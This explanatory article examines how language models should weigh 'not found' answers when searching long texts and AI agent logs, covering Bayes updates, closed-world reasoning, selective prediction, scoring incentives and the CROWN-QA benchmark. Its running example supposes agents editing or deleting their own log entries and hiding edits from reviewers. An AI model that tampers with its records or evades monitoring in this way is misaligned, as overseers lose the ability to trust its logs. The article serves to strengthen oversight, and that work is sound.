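# Calibrated abstention and "not found" answers when language models search long contexts and AI logs

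## What a "not found" answer can mean

People use large language models to search material that is too long to read themselves, including the records left by AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools such as a command line or a file editor. A not-found answer is a model's reply that the thing asked about does not appear in the material searched. A person can check a reported match by opening the file at the line in question. The practitioner's essay *"Not found" is not "does not exist"* (2026) points out that a reported absence has no such line to check. A model can also word a not-found answer just as confidently after a broken search as after a sound one.

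Suppose a reviewer asks a language model whether any agent in 1,000 transcripts edited its own log, and the model replies that it found no case. A transcript is the record of one agent's run. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which proposes a method for specifying and checking the behaviour of company agents, describes a run as a sequence of proposed actions and the observations that came back, ending in a decision and a reply to the user. A log is a collection of transcripts, and an agent's "own log" is the part that records that agent.

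The model may not have read all the transcripts. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time, is often too small for 1,000 of them, so the model has to work through them in portions or rely on retrieval. In retrieval, a search program uses an index (a prepared catalogue of the passages) to find passages that match a query, and the model sees only those.

### Five states of affairs behind one reply

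The reviewer could receive the same sentence in any of these situations.

| State of affairs | What it would look like in the 1,000 transcripts | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Absent and fully searched | No agent edited its log, the transcripts are complete, and a reliable search took in all of them | Certified negative |
| Present but missed | One transcript shows an edit, and the search passed over it | "Yes", with the passage; "unknown" if the searcher cannot vouch for the search |
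| Partly unread | The model read 700 transcripts, or only the passages that retrieval returned | Unknown |
| Incomplete record | Some runs, or some steps within them, never reached the log | Unknown |
| Vague question | "Edited" might mean deleting a line or merely adding one | Unknown, with a request to say which is meant |

A certified negative is a "no" justified by evidence that covers everything the question asks about. If nothing has turned up but the evidence is less complete than that, the correct answer is "unknown". *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) uses these two labels and compares the query scope (the agents, files and period that the question concerns) with the evidence scope (what the material actually covers). For example, a full reading of 700 transcripts can support a "no" about those 700, but not about a set of 1,000. In the paper's test items,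 the thing asked about is always missing from the text shown, so it cannot have been overlooked. The reviewer of a real log has no such guarantee, and therefore needs a reliable search as well as a complete record.

*"Not found" is not "does not exist"* gives a minimal example of a certified negative, using four invented records that each have a channel, a date and one word of text. A search for "alpha" in channel CH01 on 3 January 2026 returns nothing. Reading all four records confirms this, because the only record for that channel and day contains "beta". The conclusion applies only to those four records.

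The same essay describes a real failure. An agent, asked to verify an event, searched a chat workspace, got no results and told the person it was working for that the event had never happened, although it had. One query put a display name in a field that expected an ID, and the chat service accepted the faulty filter and returned an empty list instead of an error message. Another query produced so much output that it overflowed into a file, which the agent never opened. The agent had run a control query to confirm that the tool worked, but the control left out the faulty filter. One person's account of one incident gives no error rate, but it shows that a false negative, a "not found" answer when the thing is there, can arise without the model misreading any text.

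To distinguish such cases, Song proposes that the software label each required piece of evidence as resolved, empty match (the lookup worked and found nothing), lookup error, or stale. The software must never treat a lookup error as a "no", for example by taking an unreachable monitoring feed as proof that there is no outage. An empty match can count as a verified negative only if the source's coverage warrants it. The scheme would catch a search that crashed, but it probably would not have caught the faulty chat query, which came back looking like an ordinary empty match.

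If a record is incomplete, a model cannot find what is missing by reading it better. In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) survey large databases of facts compiled from the web and find much the same problems. The original sources have gaps, some documents are out of reach, extraction programs miss statements that are there (the best found three quarters of them on one popular test, or 75% recall), and working time runs out. Gaps in the source are especially awkward for the reviewer's question, because an agent that can edit its log may also be able to delete the entry that shows the edit.

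Vagueness is easy to overlook because a model can pick one reading without telling the user. The case studies in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should not act, include five instructions with ambiguous verbs such as "reconcile". None of the models pointed out the ambiguity to the user. Some did no harm only because they happened to choose the less risky reading, which *AgentAbstain* calls "safety-by-luck". A not-found answer can be right by the same kind of luck. If a model takes "edited" in a narrow sense, finds nothing that fits and doesn't mention the choice, a reviewer who meant a wider sense may consider the matter closed.

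### Whether a missing entry means "no"

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) sets out two rules for answering questions from a database. Under the closed-world assumption, a simple fact that the database does not prove counts as false. Under the open-world assumption, it counts as unknown unless the database proves it false. In Reiter's example, an airline clerk who finds no database entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103 reasonably concludes that the flight does not make that connection.

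In a second example, a database names four teachers, a, b, c and d, and records that a and b teach student B. The closed-world answer to "Who does not teach B?" is c and d. The open-world answer is an empty list, since nothing in the database rules out a pairing that nobody entered. Reiter saw that designers would prefer the closed world because negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones, and storing them all may be unfeasible. However, the closed-world rule presumes "total knowledge about the domain".

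Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a small database entry on Marie Curie that gives Poland as her only citizenship. If the question is whether she was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". The closed-world answer seems sensible, but the same rule also gives "no" for French citizenship, which Curie did hold. The open-world rule avoids that mistake but can never give "no" if the database stores only positive facts.

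One solution is to treat the database as complete only for certain kinds of entry. A completeness assertion states that the database holds every true entry of a given kind. If one covers the students Curie advised, and Louis de Broglie is not listed among them, we can conclude that she did not advise him. The list of her awards can still be treated as possibly incomplete. The example entry lists two awards, and if she received 37, as the survey supposes, its recall for awards is 2/37, or about 5.4%.

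A log needs the same mixed treatment. If the software that runs the agents records every tool call, and the agents cannot alter that record, the reviewer can treat tool calls as a closed world and accept a "no" from a reliable search of them. Whether the agents did something through a channel the software does not record remains an open question. A model that concludes "no agent did this" from an empty search has applied the closed-world assumption to the whole log, whether or not anyone has established that the log is complete.

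### Abstention and stated confidence

Abstention means declining to give an answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or "could not determine". Song also wants the system to name the evidence it lacks, and distinguishes abstaining from asking the user to clarify, because missing evidence and an unclear request need different remedies. "I found no such case" falls between an abstention and a "no". Literally, it describes a search, but a busy reviewer will tend to read it as a statement about the agents.

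A model can also say how confident it is in its answer, as in "I am 90% sure that no agent edited its log", which is called verbalized confidence. The model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90 of every 100 "not found" answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct.

A model can be well calibrated without searching at all. If one log in a hundred contains an edit, a model that opens none of them and always replies "not found, 99% sure" is perfectly calibrated but misses every edit. How much an empty search should change the reviewer's prior odds depends on how likely the search was to find an edit if there was one, and the stated percentage alone does not show that.

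### How unanswerable questions entered the field

Early reading tests for language systems mostly guaranteed that the passage contained the answer, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most likely. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) changed this with SQuAD 2.0, which mixed answerable questions with 53,775 new ones that the accompanying paragraph did not answer. Paid workers wrote the new questions to resemble answerable ones and made sure that each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. The systems tested estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained when it passed a threshold. On an unanswerable question, abstaining received full marks and any other response received none. The best system scored 66.3 on F1, a measure out of 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words, while people scored 89.5.

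One paragraph in SQuAD 2.0 mentions a 1937 treaty protecting whales but doesn't name it, and a question asks for the treaty's name. The treaty presumably had one, so the right answer is "unknown", not "it had no name". Another question on the same paragraph asks which laws faced significant opposition. According to the paragraph, the later laws met little opposition, which comes close to supporting the answer "none of these". SQuAD 2.0 gives both questions the same label.

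Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, objected that a question of this sort becomes answerable once someone supplies more text. They collected 1,032 questions that nobody can answer, such as whether humans are alone in the universe, and 2,337 answerable ones. A program compared each reply with a set of sentences expressing uncertainty, and a close enough match counted as recognising that the question had no answer. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, scored 75.47 and two human volunteers averaged 84.93, each on a sample of only 100 questions. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) classes this work as research on self-knowledge, a model's grasp of what it does and does not know. The reviewer's problem differs considerably, because it depends on what the transcripts cover and how much of them the model read.

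Abstention was still an unsolved problem in 2025. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models of the time on 20 datasets and found that larger models did little better and that extra training for reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average.

### Why a refusal score cannot identify a verified absence

If a test counts every refusal as correct, two models can both score 100 out of 100 on questions whose answers are not in the text, even though one reads everything and concludes that each answer is absent, while the other replies "could not determine" to any question.

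Adding answerable questions to a test helps expose a model that always refuses, but the gap in scores can be small. A system that always abstains scores 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable, and the best of the three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored only 17 points higher. A system that abstains more selectively is harder to expose. Chat systems with web search abstain more readily on invented concepts, and *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built around such concepts, suggests that they do so because the search returns zero matches. This habit would look like good judgement on a test made up of invented concepts, but the paper argues that it could also make the systems abstain on real things that are thinly covered in languages other than English.

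The label "unanswerable" also covers different cases. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts reviewed 573 unanswerable questions and judged 32% of the relevant ones too vague or ill-formed. Nearly all the rest were questions that a privacy policy could be expected to answer, but the policy in question did not. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions and attributes some to failed retrieval, where the answer was in a web article that the search had not fetched. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators rejected as unanswerable 9% of the yes/no questions from one dataset and 13% from another, although the original labels were all "yes" or "no". One question was whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, which the passage never mentioned. The omission might mean "no", but a reader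 can't tell from the passage.

Scoring the reason for a refusal helps. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered answerable questions and their source passages to introduce a known defect, such as a contradiction or a missing fact, and required the model to refuse with the matching code. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases that called for it, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, and it named the right defect 54.1% of the time. However, none of the six codes covers the case where the text addresses the question completely and the answer is no.

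*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) presents a method for analysing agent failures that includes a check on "not found" claims. When an agent reports that information is missing, a judge searches for it in the text that was in the agent's context window. This shows whether the information was absent from that text or the agent overlooked it, provided that the judge, which may be another language model, does not overlook it too. The check does not cover transcripts that never entered the context window.

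Another remedy is to build each unanswerable item from an answerable one. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) did this with 53 translation puzzles by deleting one example from each, where possible one containing a word needed for an answer. Three frontier models were told to abstain when information was missing, but they rarely did. They often still answered correctly, so some of the altered puzzles may have remained solvable or been familiar from training. Comparing the two versions shows whether a model reacts to the loss of evidence, but abstention is still the only right response to the altered version. To credit models for verifying that something is absent, a test also needs items on which "no" is correct and "I could not determine" is wrong.

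## The theory of what an empty search result shows

An empty search makes it less likely that an agent edited its log, by an amount that depends on three quantities. The prior, p, is the probability before the search that the log contains an edit. Recall, r, is the probability that the search reports an edit if there is one. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it reports an edit if there is none.

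### Bayes' rule for an empty search

A search can come back empty because it missed an edit, which has probability p(1 − r), or because there was no edit and it raised no false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an edit is there all the same:

P(present | nothing found) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

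Suppose that 10 of every 100 logs contain an edit, and that a search has 80% recall and no false positives. It finds 8 of the 10 edits and returns nothing for the other 92 logs, 2 of which contain an edit. The probability that a log contains an edit after an empty search is therefore 2/92, or 2.2%. With 40% recall, the search misses 6 edits and returns nothing for 96 logs, so the probability rises to 6/96, or 6.3%.

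The weaker search's "not found" answers are still right about 94% of the time, but most of that accuracy comes from the prior, since replying "no edit" without searching would be right 90% of the time.

| Prior | Left after an empty search, 40% recall | 80% recall | 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 16.7% | 4.8% |

Often nobody knows the prior, but we can still calculate how much an empty result should change it. If a search has recall r and false-alarm rate f, an empty result multiplies the odds of an edit by (1 − r)/(1 − f), whatever they were before. With 80% recall and no false alarms, it divides the odds by five, and readers can apply that to their own starting point. Rare false alarms make little difference. A 10% false-alarm rate, for example, raises the 2.2% to 2.4%. But if a search flags clean logs as often as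 edited ones, an empty result leaves the odds unchanged.

Recall has to be measured over all the material the question covers, including what the model never read. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one of 1,000 transcripts contains an edit, and the edit is equally likely to be in any of them. A model that reads 700 transcripts with 80% recall has an overall recall of only 56%, so if it finds nothing, there is still a 4.7% chance that one of the transcripts contains an edit. Gaps in the record also lower recall. If half of all edits leave no trace in the log, even a flawless search has 50% recall, and finding nothing still leaves a 5.3% chance that there was an edit.

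In the test items of Min and colleagues, nothing can be overlooked, so a certified negative leaves zero probability that the target is present. Nobody can guarantee 100% recall on a long real log. In practice, a "no" means that the search covered the whole log and that someone judged the remaining probability low enough.

### From one transcript to a thousand

Small probabilities add up over a large collection. Suppose that each of the 1,000 transcripts has a 0.1% chance of containing an edit, and that the search reads all of them with 80% recall and no false alarms. After an empty search, the chance that any particular transcript contains an edit is about 0.02%. The chance that at least one transcript contains an edit is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1000, or about 18%, down from 63% before the search. To bring this chance below 2%, the search would need a recall of about 98%.

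This calculation assumes that the edits are independent of each other, meaning that one agent's edit doesn't change the probability of another's. It also assumes that the misses are independent, so overlooking one edit doesn't make the search more likely to overlook the next. Neither assumption is safe for AI agents, because many of them may be copies of one model doing similar work.

An empty search is stronger evidence that there were no edits when edits come in clusters. If edits always came in groups of ten, the search would have ten chances to detect each group. Assuming its misses were independent, it would overlook a whole group about once in ten million times.

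Shared misses have the opposite effect. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the search can detect the kind of edit these agents make, in which case it finds every one, and a 20% chance that it detects none. The average recall is still 80%, but an empty result raises the probability that the search can't detect these edits from 20% to about 40%. The chance that the collection contains an edit is then 26% instead of 18%. A reviewer who knows only the average recall can't tell which figure applies.

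### What a second search adds

A second search helps only if it can find edits that the first one missed. If both searches have 80% recall and their misses are independent, together they miss only 4% of edits, and the 2.2% from the single-log example falls to 0.4%. If the second search finds half of the edits that the first one missed, the figure falls to 1.1%. If it misses exactly the same edits, the figure stays at 2.2%.

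Repeating the same search may therefore not help much. The chat query described earlier, which had a display name in the ID field, would have come back empty no matter how many times the agent ran it.

A model can repeat its errors when it answers the same question twice. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), four frontier models of late 2025 each answered 4,326 short factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The published scores imply that this check reduced wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. Roughly a third of the errors therefore remained for the first three models, and two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. Some may have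 remained because the model was too lenient in judging whether its answers agreed. The models were answering factual questions rather than searching logs, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they are a reason not to treat two runs of one model as two independent searches.

A second search is more likely to catch what the first missed if it works differently. For example, after a model has read the transcripts for suspicious passages, a program could list every command that wrote to a log file. Both searches would still miss an edit that left no trace in the record.

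### When to say "absent"

A probability doesn't settle what the model should reply. That also depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

Let an abstention cost 1 unit, for instance the time a person needs to look at the log, and let a correct answer cost nothing. Suppose a false "absent" costs 50 units. If q is the probability after the search that an edit is present, saying "absent" has an expected cost of 50q. That is less than 1 only if q is below 2%. If a false "present" costs 5 units, saying "present" has an expected cost of 5(1 − q), which is less than 1 only if q is above 80%. The full rule is:

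- "absent" if q is below 2%
- "present" if q is above 80%
- "could not determine" in between

The empty search that left a 2.2% probability of an edit falls just inside the middle range, so the right reply is "could not determine", although an edit is very unlikely. The search would have needed about 82% recall to justify "absent". A prior of 9% instead of 10% would also have justified it, by leaving a probability of 1.9%. When the figures are this close, the reviewer learns more from the probability and the assumptions behind it than from the word "absent" alone.

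The rule can also give a different reply for a whole collection than for each transcript in it. If each of the 1,000 transcripts has a 0.02% chance of containing an edit, "absent" is the right reply for any one of them. But the chance that at least one contains an edit is 18%, so the right reply for the collection is "could not determine".

A model with time left can search again instead of replying. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) treat this choice as a tradeoff between gaining information and losing reward for each extra step. In their simplest task, exactly one of several boxes holds a prize, and the model knows each box's prior probability. Each check multiplies the eventual reward by a discount factor, such as 0.9. The best policy is to commit to a box once its probability exceeds the discount factor, and otherwise to check the most likely remaining box. Even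 a small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow this policy when given the priors. On more realistic tasks, models did better when the prompt included estimated priors than when they had to infer the priors themselves.

A prize is guaranteed in that task, so each empty box makes the others more likely to hold it. In a log search, an empty transcript also makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. The same reasoning about losses applies. In the 2.2% example, abstaining carries a loss of 1 unit. If a second search that finds half of the remaining edits also came back empty, the chance of a missed edit would fall to 1.1%. The model could then answer "absent" with an expected loss of about 0.54 units. The second search is worth running if the effort it takes is equivalent to a loss of less than about 0.46 units.

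### Selective prediction

The cost rule requires a reliable probability and a measure of how bad each mistake would be, and often neither is available. Research on selective prediction, where a system answers only if its confidence passes a threshold, has developed methods that don't require them.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace the idea of abstaining to Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on what is now called the reject option. Chow worked out when a classifier should refuse to answer, assuming the underlying probabilities are fully known. The three-reply rule above also assumes this.

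El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a selective system by its answer rate, which this literature calls "coverage", and its risk, which is the error rate among the questions it answers. If a system answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 12 of them wrong, its answer rate is 60% and its risk is 2%. Raising the confidence threshold for answering usually lowers both. Plotting risk against answer rate shows how many more questions go unanswered for each reduction in risk.

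They also asked how much a system could still answer if it had to be certain of making no errors. They assumed noise-free data, for which some perfect rule exists. If there are only finitely many candidate rules, the best strategy is to answer only when all the rules that fit the training examples give the same answer. With enough examples, this leaves few questions unanswered. With infinitely many candidates, that may no longer hold. Even for simple linear classifiers, some data distributions force the system to refuse every question. Similarly, a reviewer who requires that "absent" never be wrong may end up with a system that never gives that answer.

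*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two common ways to choose the threshold. The first is to fix the highest acceptable risk and answer as many questions as possible, and the second is to fix the answer rate and minimize the risk. The second suits a reviewer who has time to check 50 of the 1,000 transcripts by hand and needs a system to decide the other 950. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts the fixed-risk approach with the older one, which assigns penalties to errors and refusals.

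Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a practical method for the fixed-risk approach. It starts with a trained classifier, a confidence score for each of its answers, and a sample of cases with known correct answers. The method sorts the sample by confidence and tries a series of thresholds. For each one, it counts the errors among the accepted answers and uses that count to estimate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It searches for the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this upper bound below the target.

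The upper bound matters because making no mistakes on a sample doesn't prove that the risk is zero. If a system answers 1,000 sample cases at one fixed threshold without a mistake, we can say with 99.9% confidence only that its error rate is below about 0.7%. The method also corrects for trying several thresholds.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence while answering almost 60% of the cases. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five guesses. On CIFAR-10, a simpler image test, the classifier got about 6.5% of the test images wrong when it answered all of them. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 79% of the images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

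The confidence scores only have to rank the answers well, not be accurate probabilities, because the labelled sample shows how many errors each threshold lets through. The quality of the ranking makes a large difference. At a 60% answer rate on a stricter version of the ImageNet test, the error rate was 10% with one score and more than 20% with another.

The cost rule needs real probabilities, and a model's stated confidence may be a poor substitute. Ding and colleagues asked a model how likely it was to answer factual questions correctly without looking anything up. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used questions with known answers to map each stated figure to the model's actual accuracy at that figure, and the gap fell to 0.029.

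### What these guarantees assume

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds if the labelled sample and the future cases are drawn independently from the same source. If a reviewer set the threshold on old logs in which agents edited entries by accident, the guarantee would not apply to new logs in which agents hide their edits.

Rare events are a second problem. If one transcript in 1,000 contains an edit, a system that always returns "absent" has a risk of only 0.1%, which would meet almost any target. The risk has to be controlled separately for the transcripts that contain an edit.

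Conformal methods can do this. Min and colleagues describe them as providing sets of possible answers or guarantees on risk. A typical method returns a set that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set for the reviewer's question contains both "present" and "absent", the result is "could not determine".

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. Suppose a search gives a suspicion score to each of 99 transcripts known to contain an edit, and then to a new transcript that also contains one. If the new transcript is the same kind of case as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of falling below the fifth-lowest of the original scores (ignoring ties). If the system reports "absent" only below that score, it will miss at most 5% of edits on average, however crude the scoring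 is.

The assumption, called exchangeability, is that the cases could have come in any order without changing the probabilities. It is slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one source, but agents that have learned to hide their edits would violate it too. The guarantee is also an average over many cases, so recall may be below 95% for some kinds of edit. The 95% is the recall, not the share of "absent" replies that are right, which still has to be calculated from the recall and the prior using Bayes' rule. Someone also has to supply transcripts that are known to contain edits, for example by planting them.

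### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Language models rarely abstain, even though it is often the right reply. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this to how developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so any answer with a chance of being right, however small, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

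In a 2026 study, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question on a factual test and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so a developer choosing between them by accuracy would pick the model that guesses.

The argument is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where even a random pick has a fair chance of being right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that with open-ended answers, guessing is worthwhile only if the model has some information to go on. Access to a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, the scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search turns up nothing conclusive.

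Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering has a positive expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, and the model should abstain. In the 2026 study, the four frontier models abstained more as the stated target rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

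The 2025 paper also makes an argument about pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model is expected to invent at least 20% of birthdays after this stage. This argument concerns facts recalled from training, so it has less bearing on searches through text given to the model.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the explanation from incentives. It argues that a language model can only generate text, so it cannot withhold an answer instead of guessing, and that rewards change the style of that text. But "I don't know" is also text, and a model can generate it more or less often. The four models' response to the stated targets is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument. So are the results of *TruthRL* (2025), where training with a right-or-wrong reward reduced abstention almost to zero, while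 a reward that treated abstention separately preserved it.

A more modest criticism is that Kalai and colleagues don't show how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that they name both a lack of ability and the reward for guessing as causes, but run no experiment to separate them.

### When "not found" is the best guess

Kalai and colleagues assume that abstaining always scores zero, but on tests such as SQuAD 2.0 it earns full marks when the text contains no answer. Their argument implies, though they don't report this, that if most questions on such a test have no answer, the best guess under right-or-wrong scoring for a model that hasn't searched is "not found" for every question.

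On a test of 100 questions, 80 of which have no answer in the text, a model that always replies "not found" scores 80 without reading anything. A model that searches with 80% recall and no false alarms scores 96, assuming it answers correctly whenever it finds the passage. If its false-alarm rate is 20%, it loses 16 points on the unanswerable questions and scores 80, the same as the model that read nothing. With 95 unanswerable questions, a false-alarm rate of only 5% puts the searching model behind, at 94.25 against 95. Training or selecting models by such a score could favour those that say "not found" too readily.

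One remedy is to score the answerable and unanswerable questions separately and average the two results. Replying "not found" to every question then scores 100% on the unanswerable questions and 0% on the answerable ones, for an average of 50%. A search with 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate scores 80% on both groups, so its average is 80%.

Another option is to penalise a false "not found" and give "could not determine" a score of zero. The earlier rule, which treats a false "absent" as 50 times as bad as an abstention, corresponds to a confidence target of 98% and a penalty of 49 points. On the test with 80 unanswerable questions, answering "not found" to every question would score −900. The search with 80% recall and no false alarms would score −100 if it replied "not found" after every empty result, because 4 of those 84 replies would be wrong. If it replied "could not determine"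 instead, it would score 16, one point for each answer it found. A search with 95% recall would miss one answer, so it would score 50 by replying "not found" after every empty result.

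## Paired tests of complete and partial evidence

A model that has read all the text it was given, and correctly found no match, still has to choose between answering "no" and "unknown". Min and colleagues built a test called CROWN-QA to isolate that choice. In every item, the thing asked about is missing from the facts shown. The main part of the test pairs items that have the same question and facts but differ in coverage, so that "no" is correct when the evidence is complete and "unknown" is correct when it is partial. A model that gives the same answer every time, whether "no" or "unknown", gets half of these paired items wrong.

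### The condition for a justified "no"

Let S(q) be the query scope and S(E) the evidence scope. "No" is correct only if both of these conditions hold:

- The evidence establishes that it covers S(E) completely.
- S(q) ⊆ S(E), which means that everything the question asks about lies inside the evidence scope.

If either condition fails, the right answer is "unknown". The second condition depends on meaning rather than matching words, so a complete record for March doesn't answer a question about April, however similar the two descriptions look.

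The paper's example asks whether any paper, in any track of an invented conference called MLConf 2024, had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". The model is given three versions of the same list of titles, and none of the titles contains the phrase.

| Source of the titles | Complete for its own scope? | Includes all tracks? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | No | Yes | Unknown |
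| Official index of the whole conference | Yes | Yes | Certified negative |
| Official index of the main track | Yes | No | Unknown |

### How the test varies coverage

The synthetic part of CROWN-QA contains 2,500 pairs based on five kinds of invented records: student records, grant rules, medical contraindications, legal and policy rules, and catalogues such as conference proceedings. Half the pairs contain complete and partial evidence, and the other half contain complete evidence and a scope mismatch, which is evidence that is complete but covers the wrong period, population, attribute or level of a hierarchy. Min and colleagues rejected mismatches that a model could spot from an obvious difference, such as two unrelated years.

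If every complete record announced itself as complete, a model could pass by looking for that word. The items therefore express coverage in four ways:

- **Explicit:** the text states that the list is complete.
- **Paraphrased:** the text uses an equivalent phrase, such as "the official registry of all X".
- **Implicit:** only the type of source indicates whether the list is complete.
- **Adversarial:** the text prominently mentions a complete source, but this does not establish that the entries shown cover the question.

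In one implicit pair, the question is whether MLConf 2025 published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both members of the pair list the same three titles. The correct answer is "no" when the titles are attributed to the "master index" of the proceedings, and "unknown" when they are attributed to the "highlights digest".

CROWN-QA also has 533 sets based on real documents, 266 from the proceedings of language-technology conferences and 267 from public drug labels. Each set has a version that covers the question, one that is complete for a narrower scope, and one that is not exhaustive. For example, one question asks whether the warnings section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees the full section, a single subsection, or a summary page stating that it omits some of the information needed to use the drug. These sets are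 less tightly controlled than the synthetic pairs because the text differs between versions.

Three scores describe the results. The over-closure rate is the share of items whose correct answer is "unknown" where the model answers "no". The under-closure rate is the share of items whose correct answer is "no" where the model answers "unknown". Paired sensitivity is the share of synthetic pairs in which the model gets both items right. It is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and averages 25% for one that flips a coin for each item.

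### Results with a plain prompt

Min and colleagues tested three small models: Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, which anyone can download, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. With a plain prompt, over-closure was 37% for Qwen, 41% for Haiku and 76% for Gemma. Under-closure was lower, at 22%, 12% and 1% respectively. Gemma got both members right in only 23% of pairs, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing.

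The plain prompt is a question about whether the "observed absence" justifies a negative answer, with the two labels as options. The wording therefore reveals that nothing turned up and that "unknown" is a possible answer, which an ordinary user's question might not do. However, a model in ordinary use can hedge its reply in ways that two labels don't allow.

These rates also show how far a reviewer can rely on a model's "no" as a sign that the evidence covers the question. Haiku replied "no" to 88% of the items with sufficient coverage and 41% of those without it. A "no" from Haiku therefore multiplies the odds of sufficient coverage by about 2.2, compared with only 1.3 for Gemma.

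The models had more trouble with partial evidence than with evidence for the wrong scope. Haiku answered "no" to both members in 68% of the pairs with partial evidence and 13% of the pairs with a scope mismatch, compared with 57% and 15% for Qwen, and 98% and 54% for Gemma.

The models did worst when only the type of source showed that the evidence was partial. With the plain prompt, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" to 25% of these items, Haiku to 13% and Gemma to none. They got 87%, 96% and 100% of the matching complete items right, but mainly because they answered "no" to nearly everything. On these items, a "no" from Haiku multiplies the odds that coverage is complete by only 1.1, and a "no" from Gemma doesn't change them.

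One partial source type is an "activity feed", a plausible name for a record of what AI agents have done. Qwen recognised in 18% of cases that an activity feed might be incomplete, Haiku in 12% and Gemma in none.

Some readers may dispute the labels on the implicit items, which Min and colleagues derived from the way they built the items rather than from human judgments. It isn't obvious that every "system of record" is complete or that every "update bulletin" is partial. Scores from human readers would help show how much of the gap comes from model error. However, all three models answered "no" to most items of all four partial types, including the "highlights digest", which is hard to read as a complete list.

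### What better prompts change

Min and colleagues tried six other prompts. One states the rule for choosing between the labels. Three more combine that rule with step-by-step reasoning, an instruction to answer "unknown" when in doubt, or a second call in which the model reviews its first answer. The last two ask for a certificate, a short form in which the model describes the two scopes before judging coverage.

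Each cell gives over-closure, under-closure and paired sensitivity, in percent.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37 / 22 / 43 | 41 / 12 / 48 | 76 / 1 / 23 |
| Rule | 27 / 13 / 60 | 13 / 20 / 67 | 45 / 5 / 51 |
| Rule and reasoning | 28 / 4 / 68 | 12 / 8 / 80 | 25 / 5 / 71 |
| Rule and "unknown" when in doubt | 13 / 31 / 57 | 12 / 22 / 66 | 31 / 7 / 62 |
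| Rule and self-check | 9 / 42 / 49 | 17 / 13 / 70 | 52 / 2 / 47 |
| Certificate | 20 / 14 / 66 | 13 / 11 / 76 | 56 / 2 / 43 |
| Certificate and reasoning | 25 / 4 / 72 | 18 / 7 / 76 | 40 / 2 / 58 |

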